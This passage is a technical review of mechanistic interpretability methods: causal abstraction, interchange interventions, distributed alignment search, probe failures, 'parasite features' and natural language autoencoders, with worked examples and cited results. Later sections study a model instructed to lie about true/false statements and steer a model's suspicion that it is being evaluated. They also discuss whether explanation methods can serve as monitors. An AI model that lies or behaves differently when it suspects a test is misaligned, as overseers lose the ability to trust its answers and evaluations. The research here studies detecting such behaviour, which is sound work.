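3. The tester runs the network on the base, overwrites L with the recorded activations, and lets the later layers finish.

If the network also gives 12, this pair of inputs supports the hypothesis. If it gives 6, the swap changed nothing, and if it gives 15, the swap also carried over the source's z.

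Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which network and algorithm agree. For n inputs,

IIA = (1/n²) · Σ_b Σ_s [N(b; L ← s) = A(b; S ← s)].

N(b; L ← s) is the network's output on base b when L is set to its value on source s, and A(b; S ← s) is the algorithm's output on b when S is set to its value on s. The square bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. To swap k variables at once, each from its own source, the tester averages over all n^(k+1) combinations of base and sources. Large networks have too many inputs for this, so researchers use a sample of them.

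The alignment map matches each variable in the algorithm with the part of the activations that represents it, here S with L. If every swap in the algorithm has the same effect as the corresponding swap in the network, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment map. An IIA below 100% means the algorithm describes the network only approximately.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences combined quantifiers and negation, as in "every baker eats no bread". A fine-tuned BERT got 88% right, and an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46%. The swaps showed that BERT partly followed the logical rules used to generate the labels, but revealed no such structure in the LSTM.

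### One swap by hand

A smaller example comes from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The network takes two bits, p and q, and must output p AND q. It computes two hidden numbers,

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8.

| p | q | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ | Output |
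|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| 0 | 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | false |
| 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | false |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |

The hypothesised algorithm copies p and q, then combines the copies. One guess is that h₁ is the copy of p and h₂ the copy of q. The test for p uses (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. In the algorithm, p becomes 1 and q is still 1, so the output is "true". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ is still 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the output is "false", and the guess fails on this pair.

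This is the only one of the 16 pairs on which it fails, so the IIA is 94%. But making no edit would score 75%, because replacing p changes the right answer in only four of the 16 pairs. An IIA therefore has to be compared with the score for making no edit on the same pairs.

The network does contain copies of p and q, but each is spread over both numbers, because the weights rotate the input by 20 degrees. Rotating back gives

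y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = p and y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = q.

Swapping y₁ in the failed pair turns (0, 1) into (1, 1). Rotating this forward again gives h = (0.60, 1.28), and the network outputs "true". All 16 pairs now agree, although only the alignment map has changed.

### Distributed alignment search

In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Earlier researchers tried many groups of neurons and kept the best, which is slow and misses any variable spread over neurons that also encode other variables. Distributed alignment search, introduced by Geiger and colleagues in 2023, learns the rotation by gradient descent.

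1. The tester chooses a layer and the number of dimensions, k, that each variable may occupy.
2. The tester samples pairs of inputs and uses the algorithm to work out the right output after each swap.
3. A matrix R rotates the activations of base and source. The first k rotated numbers of the base take the source's values, the inverse of R rotates the result back, and the rest of the network runs on it.
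4. Gradient descent adjusts R to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's. The network's own weights don't change.

When the variable occupies a single direction v of length 1, the edit is

h′ = h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b) v,

where h_b and h_s are the activations on base and source. Amnesic probing would only subtract (v·h_b) v, whereas the swap also puts in the source's value.

Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a task that psychologists use to study relational reasoning. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z, and the answer is "true" if (w = x) = (y = z), meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs. They trained a small network to do this perfectly and tested three hypotheses about its first layer, which had 16 neurons.

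| Hypothesised variables | Distributed alignment search | Best group of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| w = x and y = z | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| w = x only | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| The identity of w | 0.52 | 0.50 |

An algorithm that stores w and computes the rest in the last step also solves the task perfectly, so task accuracy can't distinguish it from one that computes both equalities, but the swaps do. IIA for the two equalities drops to 0.57 in the second layer and 0.50 in the third. The scores are the best of three runs, measured on the same pairs that trained the rotation.

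A learned rotation might also produce a high score by itself. Geiger and colleagues checked this with untrained networks, which perform at chance on the task. In small networks, learning a rotation could not raise IIA above chance. IIA did rise in networks whose hidden layers were orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input, because a wide random layer has so many directions that some happen to affect the output in the required way.

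### What a swap shows that erasure does not

The two-bit network has a layer that holds a, b and c = a XOR b. Erasing c showed that the network needs c, but the result would be the same if c encoded something else that the answer depended on. Replacing c with its value from a second input makes the output equal the second input's XOR on every pair, as it should if the network uses c as the XOR. Swapping a in the same way has no effect, although a linear probe can read a perfectly. Geiger and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a variable must affect the output to pass the swap test, whereas a probe can accurately read a variable that has no effect.

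Canby and colleagues raise the problem that deletion leaves unnatural activations. A swap also reduces this problem because the network itself produces the source's value, although combining that value with the rest of the base's activation can still create an unusual activation.

A perfect IIA does not show that the network has already computed the variable where the tester makes the swap. Suppose the layer held only a and b, and the next layer computed the XOR. Replacing both a and b with the source's values would make the output equal the source's XOR on every pair. The tester could wrongly conclude that this layer holds a XOR b.

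In 2023, Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another, using pairs such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". The hypothesised algorithm has one variable for whether the first word implies the second (a taxi is a car) and another for whether the sentence contains a negation, which reverses the answer. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 1.00 in BERT's ninth layer, with 256 dimensions for each variable.

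They then learned a second rotation inside the dimensions for word implication, to see whether these split into one part for each word. They did, with an IIA of 0.98. What had looked like the judgement "taxi implies car" was a pair of word identities, from which later layers could work out the judgement. In the equality network, the same test scored 0.51, so its representation of w = x doesn't contain w in any form that the rotation could isolate. This second test is cheap, and a tester needs it before saying that a probe reads a conclusion and not its premises. (Their comparison with groups of neurons is unreliable for BERT, because all nine scores from the brute-force search are identical to those for the equality network, presumably through a copying error.)

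### Probes whose directions do nothing

A linear probe's weights define a direction, so the tester can swap two inputs' activations along it and see whether the output changes accordingly. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) did this in *Pretty Linear Liars* for regression probes, which predict a number such as a year. They found that the probes with the smallest prediction errors could have directions that hardly affect the network.

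The reason lies in how regression sets the weights. Describe the activations by their principal components, which are uncorrelated directions. The probe's weight on each component is then

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the covariance between the component and the target, σ² is the component's variance, n is the number of examples, and λ is the ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. Ordinary least squares has no penalty, so λ = 0.

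Suppose there are 100 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. One component has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.9 with the target. Another has a variance of 0.0001 and is unrelated to the target, but with so few examples, chance typically gives it a covariance of about 0.001. Without a penalty, the useful component gets a weight of 0.9 and the unrelated one gets 0.001 / 0.0001 = 10. With λ = 1, λ/n is 0.01 and the weights become 0.89 and 0.10. A swap along the unpenalised probe's direction mostly changes the unrelated component, on which base and source hardly differ, so the network's activation barely changes.

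Emneby and colleagues used two networks. One was a four-layer transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process with three hidden states. The best possible predictor of the next symbol has to track the probability of each state, and these probabilities can be computed exactly, so the correct output after an edit is known. The other network was Llama-2-7B, which completed "[name] was born in 19" for 8,000 people. In Llama, they swapped the component along one direction between two people's activations in layer 8 and compared the decade the model then predicted with the source person's decade. The table also includes distributed alignment search, which learns its direction from the swaps.

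| Network | Method | Error of the probe's predictions | Error of the output after the edit | Angle to the direction from alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Unpenalised probe | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | Alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Unpenalised probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
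| Llama-2-7B | Ridge probe | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | Alignment search | 0.689 | 6.4 | 0° |

In both networks, the unpenalised probe predicts the target best, but its direction affects the output least. On Llama, its error after the swap is 13.7, the same as with no swap. The errors are squared, so an error of 13.7 means the answer is off by about 3.7 decades. The ridge probe reduces this to about 2.7 decades, and alignment search to about 2.5. Even the best single direction in this layer therefore controls only part of the model's answer.

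Testing a probe on new examples doesn't reliably detect the problem. It would have worked on Llama, where the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on people it hadn't trained on, while the ridge probe's stayed at about 0.28. But on the small transformer, the unpenalised probe was still ten times as accurate as the ridge probe on new sequences, even though its direction had no effect.

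As the penalty λ grows, the probe's own predictions get steadily worse, while the error after the swap falls and then rises again. Emneby and colleagues recommend trying a range of penalties and keeping the one whose direction gives the best result when swapped. They chose λ on the same data they report, which favours the ridge probe a little. But they had only about a dozen candidates, and none was trained with information about swaps, so it is informative that the chosen direction came within 30 degrees of the one that alignment search found from swaps alone.

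They also checked whether many inert components might have an effect together. On Llama, they ran alignment search within the 100 components to which the unpenalised probe gave the most weight, and found no effective direction. This check is incomplete because those components hold only 35% of the probe's squared weight. On the small transformer, the top seven components hold over 99.9% of the squared weight, and the search found no effective direction there either.

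The results cover one language model and probes that predict numbers, whereas most probes are classifiers. They still show that a model may use a property even when changing the value a probe reads has no effect on the model's output. Llama's predictions depend on a representation of the birth year, but the unpenalised probe found a different direction that also happens to predict the year. Jiang's example of a property stored twice shows that erasure can mislead in the same way.

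### Dormant pathways

Like the failed swap with the unpenalised probe, a successful swap can be misleading about the network. In 2024, Makelov and others described an "interpretability illusion", in which a swap changes the output as expected, but through a part of the network that is normally inactive. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe the mechanism as a combination of two directions. Inputs with and without the property differ along the first, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second affects the output, but ordinary inputs don't vary along it.

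A layer of three numbers can reproduce this. The first, p, holds the property, which is either +1 or −1. The second, q, is a copy of p that no later layer reads. The third, r, is 0 on every ordinary input. The output is positive if p + 2r is greater than 0, so on ordinary inputs it depends only on p.

Let the base be (−1, −1, 0) and the source (1, 1, 0), and swap along v = (0, 1, 1)/√2. The base and source differ by √2 along v, so the edit adds √2 · v = (0, 1, 1) and gives

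h′ = (−1, 0, 1).

Now p + 2r = 1, and the output changes from negative to positive, as it should if the property had changed. The swap works in the other direction too, so IIA is 100%. But the edit leaves p unchanged. It gets the source's value from the unread copy and passes it to the output through the inactive number. A probe along v would read the property perfectly, and the swap would wrongly suggest that the network uses what the probe reads.

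Makelov and others considered such a direction unfaithful because it relies on a component that later layers ignore. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu and others replied that this can't be the criterion, because a direction the network uses may also lie partly in a region that later layers ignore. Suppose a network writes a variable equally to two numbers and later reads only the first. The variable's direction is (1, 1)/√2, and swapping along it has exactly the effect the tester wants, even though later layers ignore the second number.

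The reply is right about the criterion, but in Wu and others' case the swap produces an activation that an ordinary input could also produce, while in the three-number example it produces (−1, 0, 1), which no input does. A tester can therefore compare the swapped activations with ordinary ones and distrust a swap that lands far from all of them. Checking only that the swapped value is natural isn't enough, because in the three-number example the value along v also comes from the source input, and the illusion still occurs. This weakens Emneby and colleagues' argument that their swaps on Llama carry little risk of the illusion because they copy only values that the source person's activations really had.

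### Unrestricted alignment maps

Alignment search uses rotations because many researchers think that networks represent variables as directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and the map can be any function that has an inverse. There is evidence that networks encode some variables nonlinearly, which a rotation would miss, so there is a reason to allow more flexible maps. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no restriction on the map, any algorithm that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it. They make five assumptions:

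- There are only countably many possible inputs, as there are for text.
- Different inputs always give different activations, in every layer. Nikolaou and colleagues have since proved a version of this for trained language models.
- In every layer, for each possible output there is some activation that makes the network produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which it computes them.
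- The network solves the task.

The reasoning is easiest to follow for a single layer and a single variable, and roughly goes like this.

1. Every input has its own activation, so a flexible map can translate each activation into a pair of codes. One code goes into the slot for the variable, and the other into the slot for everything else. Both codes can identify the whole input.
2. A swap combines the source's code in the variable's slot with the base's code in the other slot. No ordinary input produces this combination, so the map is free to translate it back into any activation at all.
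3. For each combination, work out what the algorithm would output after the swap, and choose an activation that makes the network output exactly that.
4. There are only countably many combinations, but uncountably many activations. There is therefore enough room to give every combination an activation of its own, which a map with an inverse requires.

When base and source are the same input, the swap leaves the activation unchanged, so the network's ordinary answer has to match the algorithm's. This case requires the assumption that the network solves the task. In all other cases, the map is essentially a lookup table with the algorithm's answer built in, and the network only converts the chosen activation into an output.

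Such a table exists, but training might not find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested three types of map: single neurons, rotations, and a nonlinear network that can be run backwards. They first repeated the equality task. With rotations, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found, but with the nonlinear map it was close to perfect in every layer. So the finding that the equalities are in the first layer and not in the third depends on the choice of map. The hypothesis that the network stores only w still scored about 50% with every map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to their nonlinear map being too small. With the most complex map, they got an IIA of over 80% on a network with random weights, whereas Geiger and colleagues had found nothing in small random networks using rotations.

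They then tested Pythia language models of four sizes on sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one variable for whether the giver was named first or second, and outputs the other person's name. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. The nonlinear map aligned the algorithm with all four trained models, including the two that couldn't do the task. It aligned perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size, and slightly less well with the two small models after training.

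In the 410-million-parameter model, IIA during training depended heavily on the type of map. The model started to do the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer nonlinear map reached near-perfect IIA at every stage, even before training began. With rotations, IIA rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and was near perfect only at the end. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to believe that the model represents the variable linearly, but that they can't formally justify the inference. Rotations aren't entirely reliable either, since their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy.

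In a further experiment, they trained the maps on one set of names and tested them on sentences with other names. IIA was low, as expected if the maps had learned which activation produces each name. The same maps had done well on new sentences with familiar names, so whether a test on new inputs can reveal this problem depends on how much those inputs differ from the training inputs.

Pimentel, a co-author of this work, showed in 2020 that a perfect probe gives no information about the representations it reads, and the two results have the same structure. Researchers never agreed on how complex a probe should be, and Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case how complex a map should be. They suggest rotations where there is reason to think the variable is linear, and otherwise some trade-off between the map's complexity and its accuracy.

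### Parasite features

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't remove the problem, because a combination of two unrelated directions can still pass the swap test. One direction separates inputs by some property, and the other changes the output. Sutter and colleagues (2026) call this combination a parasite feature. Unlike the illusion Makelov and others describe, a parasite feature doesn't require an inactive or unread direction. The network may use both directions, but for different things.

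They illustrate it with a rule that no English speaker follows, in which the verb is singular if the subject is a man and plural if the subject is a woman ("the woman next to the counter are"). Suppose a layer holds two numbers, g for the subject's gender (−1 for a man, 1 for a woman) and n for grammatical number, and the network writes "are" if n is greater than 0. Every subject in the test is singular, so n is always −1.5 and the network always writes "is".

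Two other numbers, z₁ = g and z₂ = n − 2g, also describe each activation. This linear map loses no information, because n = z₂ + 2z₁. For a sentence about a man, z₁ = −1 and z₂ = 0.5. Swapping in z₁ = 1 from a sentence about a woman, while keeping z₂ fixed, gives n = 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, and the network writes "are". Gender seems to control the verb only because z₂ is defined so that changing z₁ while z₂ stays fixed must change n.

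A rotation can do this to a smaller extent. It reads and writes along the same direction, so if base and source differ only in gender, it can shift n by at most half the difference in g. Here the limit is 1, which would only bring n up to −0.5. A general linear map can multiply the difference by any factor. Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map with the required effect exists if

gap / spread > (max + threshold) / (2 × separation).

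The threshold is how far along the output direction an activation must be to reliably give one answer or the other. The gap is the smallest distance between any ordinary activation and that threshold, and the max is the furthest that ordinary activations go along the output direction. The separation is how far each group lies from the midpoint between the groups along the property's direction, and the spread is the largest difference within a group.

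The swap multiplies the difference between source and base along the property's direction by some number m. If source and base belong to different groups, the difference is more than 2 × separation, so the swap changes the answer when m × 2 × separation is at least max + threshold. If they belong to the same group, the difference is at most spread, so the swap keeps the answer the same when m × spread is below the gap. If the inequality holds, some m satisfies both requirements. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations, with stricter conditions.

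The experiments used maps that rotate the activations and then apply a general linear map to two of the rotated dimensions, so they are only slightly more flexible than rotations. On Pythia-1B, such maps made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. This wouldn't mislead anyone, because the unedited model doesn't follow that rule.

Addition is a harder case. *Parasite Features* tests a published benchmark's suggestion that a model adding two-digit numbers may have a variable for carrying the one. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, which has no carry, swapping in the source's value of this variable should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama-3.1-8B gets 99.1% of such sums right. Searching with rotations had not revealed the variable in this model, but searching with the more flexible maps revealed a direction in layer 20 that passed the test. A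 researcher could easily conclude that the variable exists and that rotations were too simple to detect it.

Sutter and colleagues give three reasons to think that it is a parasite.

- They trained maps to make the same carry signal raise or lower the answer by n, for every n from 1 to 9. All of them succeeded on at least 96.6% of swaps. A real carry changes the answer by exactly ten.
- They deleted the two dimensions that the map had found, and accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13.
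- They moved activations to every point on a grid over the two dimensions and recorded how the answer changed. Ordinary activations lay in a region where the answer stays the same, with carry and no-carry sums separated along one diagonal. The answer changed along the other diagonal. When they did the same for real subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B, singular and plural subjects each lay inside the region that produces their own verb.

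The attempt to fit a wrong rule is the strongest evidence, because it shows that the map would have passed the swap test whatever the carry did. The deletion is weaker evidence, because networks can compensate for deleted components, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, and the carry may also be stored in other dimensions, as in Jiang's networks. The grid distinguishes the two cases clearly, but it works only when the map uses few enough dimensions to plot.

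None of these checks is a general remedy, and *Parasite Features* doesn't claim otherwise. It recommends using more flexible maps where simple ones fail and checking each result for parasites. Finding a parasite doesn't show that the network lacks the variable. Llama may well represent the carry in a nonlinear way that neither type of map can find.

### Restricting the map and testing it

A learned alignment map can have the same problem as a probe. The tester trains it on labels computed by the hypothesised algorithm, and if the map is expressive enough, it can do the inference that the tester wants to attribute to the network, as the lookup table does.

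The most direct restriction is to use a map with limited capacity. A rotation with one or two swapped dimensions can't store a table of answers, although in a wide enough layer it may still find something useful by chance. A stricter option is to take the direction from a probe before making any swaps. Emneby and colleagues used the effects of swaps only to choose their ridge probe's penalty, so the probe had almost no opportunity to find a pathway that merely produced the right output. If swapping along such a direction changes the output as predicted, this is better evidence than the same IIA from a map trained on swaps. However, a failure provides little evidence about the network, as the unpenalised probe showed.

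A map trained on swaps needs testing on inputs that differ from the training inputs in content, not just in wording. Testing on new names exposed the nonlinear map on the Pythia models, but such a test doesn't reliably expose a parasite. In another experiment in *Parasite Features*, Llama-3.1-8B judged the sentiment of sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". A map learned to make the topic control the model's answer, so that swapping in an entertainment noun pushed it towards "positive" and a food noun towards "negative". Sutter and colleagues tested the map on nouns and adjectives it hadn't been trained on, and it still made the intended answer about 37 times more likely relative to the other answer.

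The map generalised because the model represents the difference between food and entertainment and has a direction that affects sentiment, but only the map connects the two. A high IIA on new inputs therefore rules out memorisation but not a parasite, so the tester also has to train the same type of map on a rule that the network certainly doesn't follow. If that map scores as well as the map for the hypothesised rule, the IIA is no evidence for the hypothesis.

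## Scoring the network and the reader after the same intervention

The joint test uses a single edit to score both the target network, which erasures and swaps test, and the reader, which text-only baselines and conflict cases test. The tester changes some activations, lets the network finish, gives the reader the same changed activations, and records the network's output and the reader's answer. If the reader reports a value that the network later uses, replacing that value should change the output and the answer in the same way. If the reader works out its answer from something else in the activations, some edits should change only one of them.

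### Sixteen pairs in the two-bit network

The two-bit network outputs c = a XOR b, and one of its layers holds a, b and c. Reader 1 reports c, and Reader 2 computes the XOR from a and b. The base input is (0, 1), for which the layer holds (0, 1, 1), and the source input is (1, 1), for which it holds (1, 1, 0).

Copying only c from source to base gives (0, 1, 0). The network and Reader 1 now give 0, but Reader 2 still gives 1 because a and b still differ. Copying only a and b gives (1, 1, 1). The network and Reader 1 then give 1, as they did before the edit, and Reader 2 gives 0.

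Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs of base and source. The table shows the number of pairs on which each reader agrees with the network after the edit.

| Edit | Network's output | Reader 1 agrees | Reader 2 agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap c only | Follows the source | 16 | 8 |
| Swap a and b, keep c | Stays as it was | 16 | 8 |
| Swap a, b and c | Follows the source | 16 | 16 |
| Swap a and b one layer earlier, before the network computes c | Follows the source | 16 | 16 |

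Reader 2's eight agreements in the first two rows are all on pairs whose base and source have the same XOR, where the edit couldn't have separated the readers. The tester should therefore score only the set D of pairs on which the value differs:

agreement = (1/|D|) · Σ₍b,s₎ [R(b; L ← s) = N(b; L ← s)].

N(b; L ← s) is the network's output on base b when location L takes its value from source s, and R(b; L ← s) is the reader's answer from the same edited activations. The sum runs over the pairs in D. When L is c, Reader 1 scores 8 out of 8 and Reader 2 scores 0 out of 8. The last two rows of the table can't distinguish between the readers even on these pairs, because the edit changes the premises and the conclusion together.

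### Reading the four outcomes

Agreement alone is ambiguous, because the network's and the reader's answers also match when the edit affects neither. The tester has to record whether each answer changed.

| | Reader's answer changes as predicted | Reader's answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Network's output changes as predicted** | The reader depends on the edited value, or on something the edit changed with it | The reader gets its answer from somewhere else |
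| **Network's output stays the same** | The reader uses information that the network doesn't use from that point on | The edit may have missed, so the result is uninformative |

If both the network's output and the reader's answer change, the strength of the evidence depends on how narrow the edit was. Swapping c alone supports the claim that Reader 1 reads c, but swapping the whole layer gives no evidence about either reader.

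If swapping c changes the network's output but not the reader's answer, the reader may be inferring c from a and b, as Reader 2 does, or it may be reporting a copy of c that the network never uses. Swapping a and b distinguishes these cases, because Reader 2's answer follows the new bits while the answer of a reader that reports the copy stays the same. The tester therefore needs both edits, one to the conclusion c and one to the premises a and b.

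Emneby and colleagues tested an unpenalised probe on Llama-2-7B. A swap along the probe's direction hardly changed the model's output, but it had to change the probe's answer because the swap set exactly the quantity that the probe reads.

### A probe for "I know this"

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) came close to the joint test when they asked whether a language model's confidence comes from the same parts of the network as its answers. They had eight models of two to thirteen billion parameters each answer every question 32 times. For each model, they trained a linear probe on the last layer's activations to predict the share of correct answers. They then intervened on the model and recorded its accuracy, m, and the probe's confidence, p.

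Their main method, causal tracing, takes three runs. A clean run processes a question such as "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?" A corrupted run replaces the starting vectors of the name with zeros. A restored run is also corrupted, except that one activation gets back its value from the clean run. If the probe depends on the same parts of the network as the answer does, restoring an activation should bring back the same fraction of both:

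(m_restored − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted) = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted).

On a sample of 100 factual questions, this prediction explained more than 60% of the variance in m in most cases. Shuffling the locations almost never produced as good a fit. The probe usually reacted more strongly to an intervention than the model did.

Teplica and colleagues also set the output of one component at a time to zero. The fit was looser, with a median R² of 0.33, but better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. They compared the loss of accuracy with the absolute change in the probe's confidence, because severe damage to a model can make the probe more confident. This measure is lenient because a probe that becomes more confident as the model gets worse counts in favour of their hypothesis, whereas in a joint test the same result would count against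 the probe. A stricter comparison, which predicted that accuracy after the damage would equal the probe's confidence, still beat chance in 27 of the 38 combinations.

Teplica and colleagues conclude that on questions of factual recall, largely the same parts of a model produce its answers and its confidence. Their evidence is good, but it identifies locations, and a location can hold several values. Zeroing a name removes information that both the network and any reader would need. A reader that recovered the name and judged for itself how well known the person is would also lose confidence in the corrupted run, and regain it when the name was restored. A linear probe is unlikely to make that judgement unaided. Zeroing the name corresponds to swapping a and b in the two-bit network before it has computed c.

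The cases where the model's and the probe's scores diverge are more informative. In "What is the owner of Google Street View?", restoring the activation at the word "Google" made the right answer, also "Google", less likely than in the corrupted run, while the probe's confidence rose. This was common when the answer appeared in the question. Teplica and colleagues suggest that the model has a mechanism that stops it from copying words from its input. Whatever the reason, the probe's confidence on these questions doesn't follow the model's chance of being right.

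### Features that a probe shares with the model

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, recorded both outcomes directly. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly and applied a linear probe that detects whether a statement is true. The probe separates true from false statements almost perfectly (AUC 0.98).

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of 16,384. They ranked the features in two ways, by how closely each feature's direction lines up with the probe's weights and by how much a small change in the feature would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings, and 22 were in the top 200 of both. The researchers then subtracted sets of 16 features from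 the activations and measured how often the model's answer flipped and how far the probe's score moved.

| 16 features removed | Model's answers that flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Those that contribute most to the probe's score when active | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Those high in both rankings ("shared") | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Those most aligned with the probe's weights | 6.1% | 0.16 |
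| Those the model's answer is most sensitive to | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe move the probe's output three times as far as the shared features do, but flip half as many of the model's answers. A probe's weights alone therefore don't identify what the model uses. Tiwari and colleagues had already dropped another truth probe, a logistic regression, because the features it weighted most changed with the training penalty, even though its training accuracy stayed at 98% or above for every penalty. Emneby and colleagues found the same weakness in regression probes.

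The first row of the table limits the claim in the paper's title. The features in that row were chosen by how much they contribute to the probe's score, taking into account how strongly each one is active. Removing them changed the outputs of both the probe and the model more than removing any other set did. Deleting the probe's direction flipped 18.1% of the answers. The probe therefore reads something the model uses, though most answers stay the same without it.

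The shared features are a less clear success than the paper suggests. They barely move the probe, although the paper describes them as influencing both outcomes. Their advantage over the features that only the probe weights also shrank on new data. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the shared set flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe-only set 8.5%. Flips peaked at 31% with 96 shared features and fell to 10% with all 126, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer the other way.

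They also treat the direction of the flips as a sign of causal control, since 86 answers went from "True" to "False" and only 4 went the other way. But the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so there were few "False" answers to flip. The intervention flipped 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" answers, which is a much smaller imbalance.

Tiwari and colleagues removed features instead of swapping values, so they could only count changes, not compare them with a predicted answer. If a model lies by checking whether a statement is true and answering the opposite, then giving a true statement the truth signal of a false one should change the probe's answer from true to false and the model's answer from "False" to "True". Because the two answers should change in opposite directions, a tester has to write down a prediction for each in advance.

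### Explanations that turn back into activations

When the reader's answer is a written explanation, researchers can run the test in reverse by editing the answer and observing the network. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues allow this because they include a second model, the reconstructor, that turns a written description back into an activation. On three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variance.

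A tester can therefore edit an activation in plain English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in Claude Opus 4.6, using a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the descriptions suggested the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit".

1. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, and changed related words to match ("carrots" became "cheese").
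2. The reconstructor turned the original and the edited description into activations, and they subtracted one from the other to get a difference Δ.
3. They replaced the model's activation at the end of the line, h, with h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖, where α sets the strength of the edit, and let the model continue.

With a strong enough edit, the model no longer ended the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a success rate of about half, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the activation outright with the reconstructed one had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

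In this experiment the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description of a single token made odd answers more frequent, even though the edit didn't name those numbers. A random edit had less effect. However, the behaviour is fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

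They also ran the test in the usual direction, on whether Opus 4.6 suspects that it is being evaluated. They subtracted the activations for a matched control prompt from those for a prompt stating that the model is being tested, and added the resulting vector to every layer. On all six evaluations they tried, the share of transcripts whose descriptions mentioned a test rose when they added the vector and fell when they subtracted it. In three other evaluations, subtracting more of the vector steadily reduced both these mentions and the model's own remarks about being tested. The descriptions and the remarks changed together, but the edit reached every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, so the result mainly shows that the verbalizer can recognise the vector.

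Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a verbalizer could in principle infer things that the activation doesn't contain. In one of their cases, a rigged calculator returned 492, but Opus 4.6 ignored it and reported the correct answer, 491. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and was relying on that. But a verbalizer that recovered the problem could have calculated the answer itself. The researchers therefore checked with an attribution graph, a map of which internal features contribute to an output, and found features for "ends in 91" that were active on the original problem, before the calculator returned its result.

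### Identifying a state without saying what it does

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction doesn't make an explanation true. They imagine an activation described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part of the description identifies the activation and may be all the reconstructor needs. The second part describes what the activation does. Replacing it with a false account would change the reconstruction score only as far as the new wording changed the rebuilt activation.

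Some results fit this argument. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims related to the text also hurt more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld point out that closeness to the text would produce this ranking without any reward for truth. All the deleted claims were about the input, so the experiment did not test claims about the model's processing. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an activation's explanation can be identified perfectly among explanations of other activations. It conjectures that the explanations can't distinguish a true account of an activation from one with a single false claim. Bazzani and Mossing found that their auditing evaluations all improved early in training but that some got worse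 when training continued, which is hard to explain if better reconstruction always meant better explanations.

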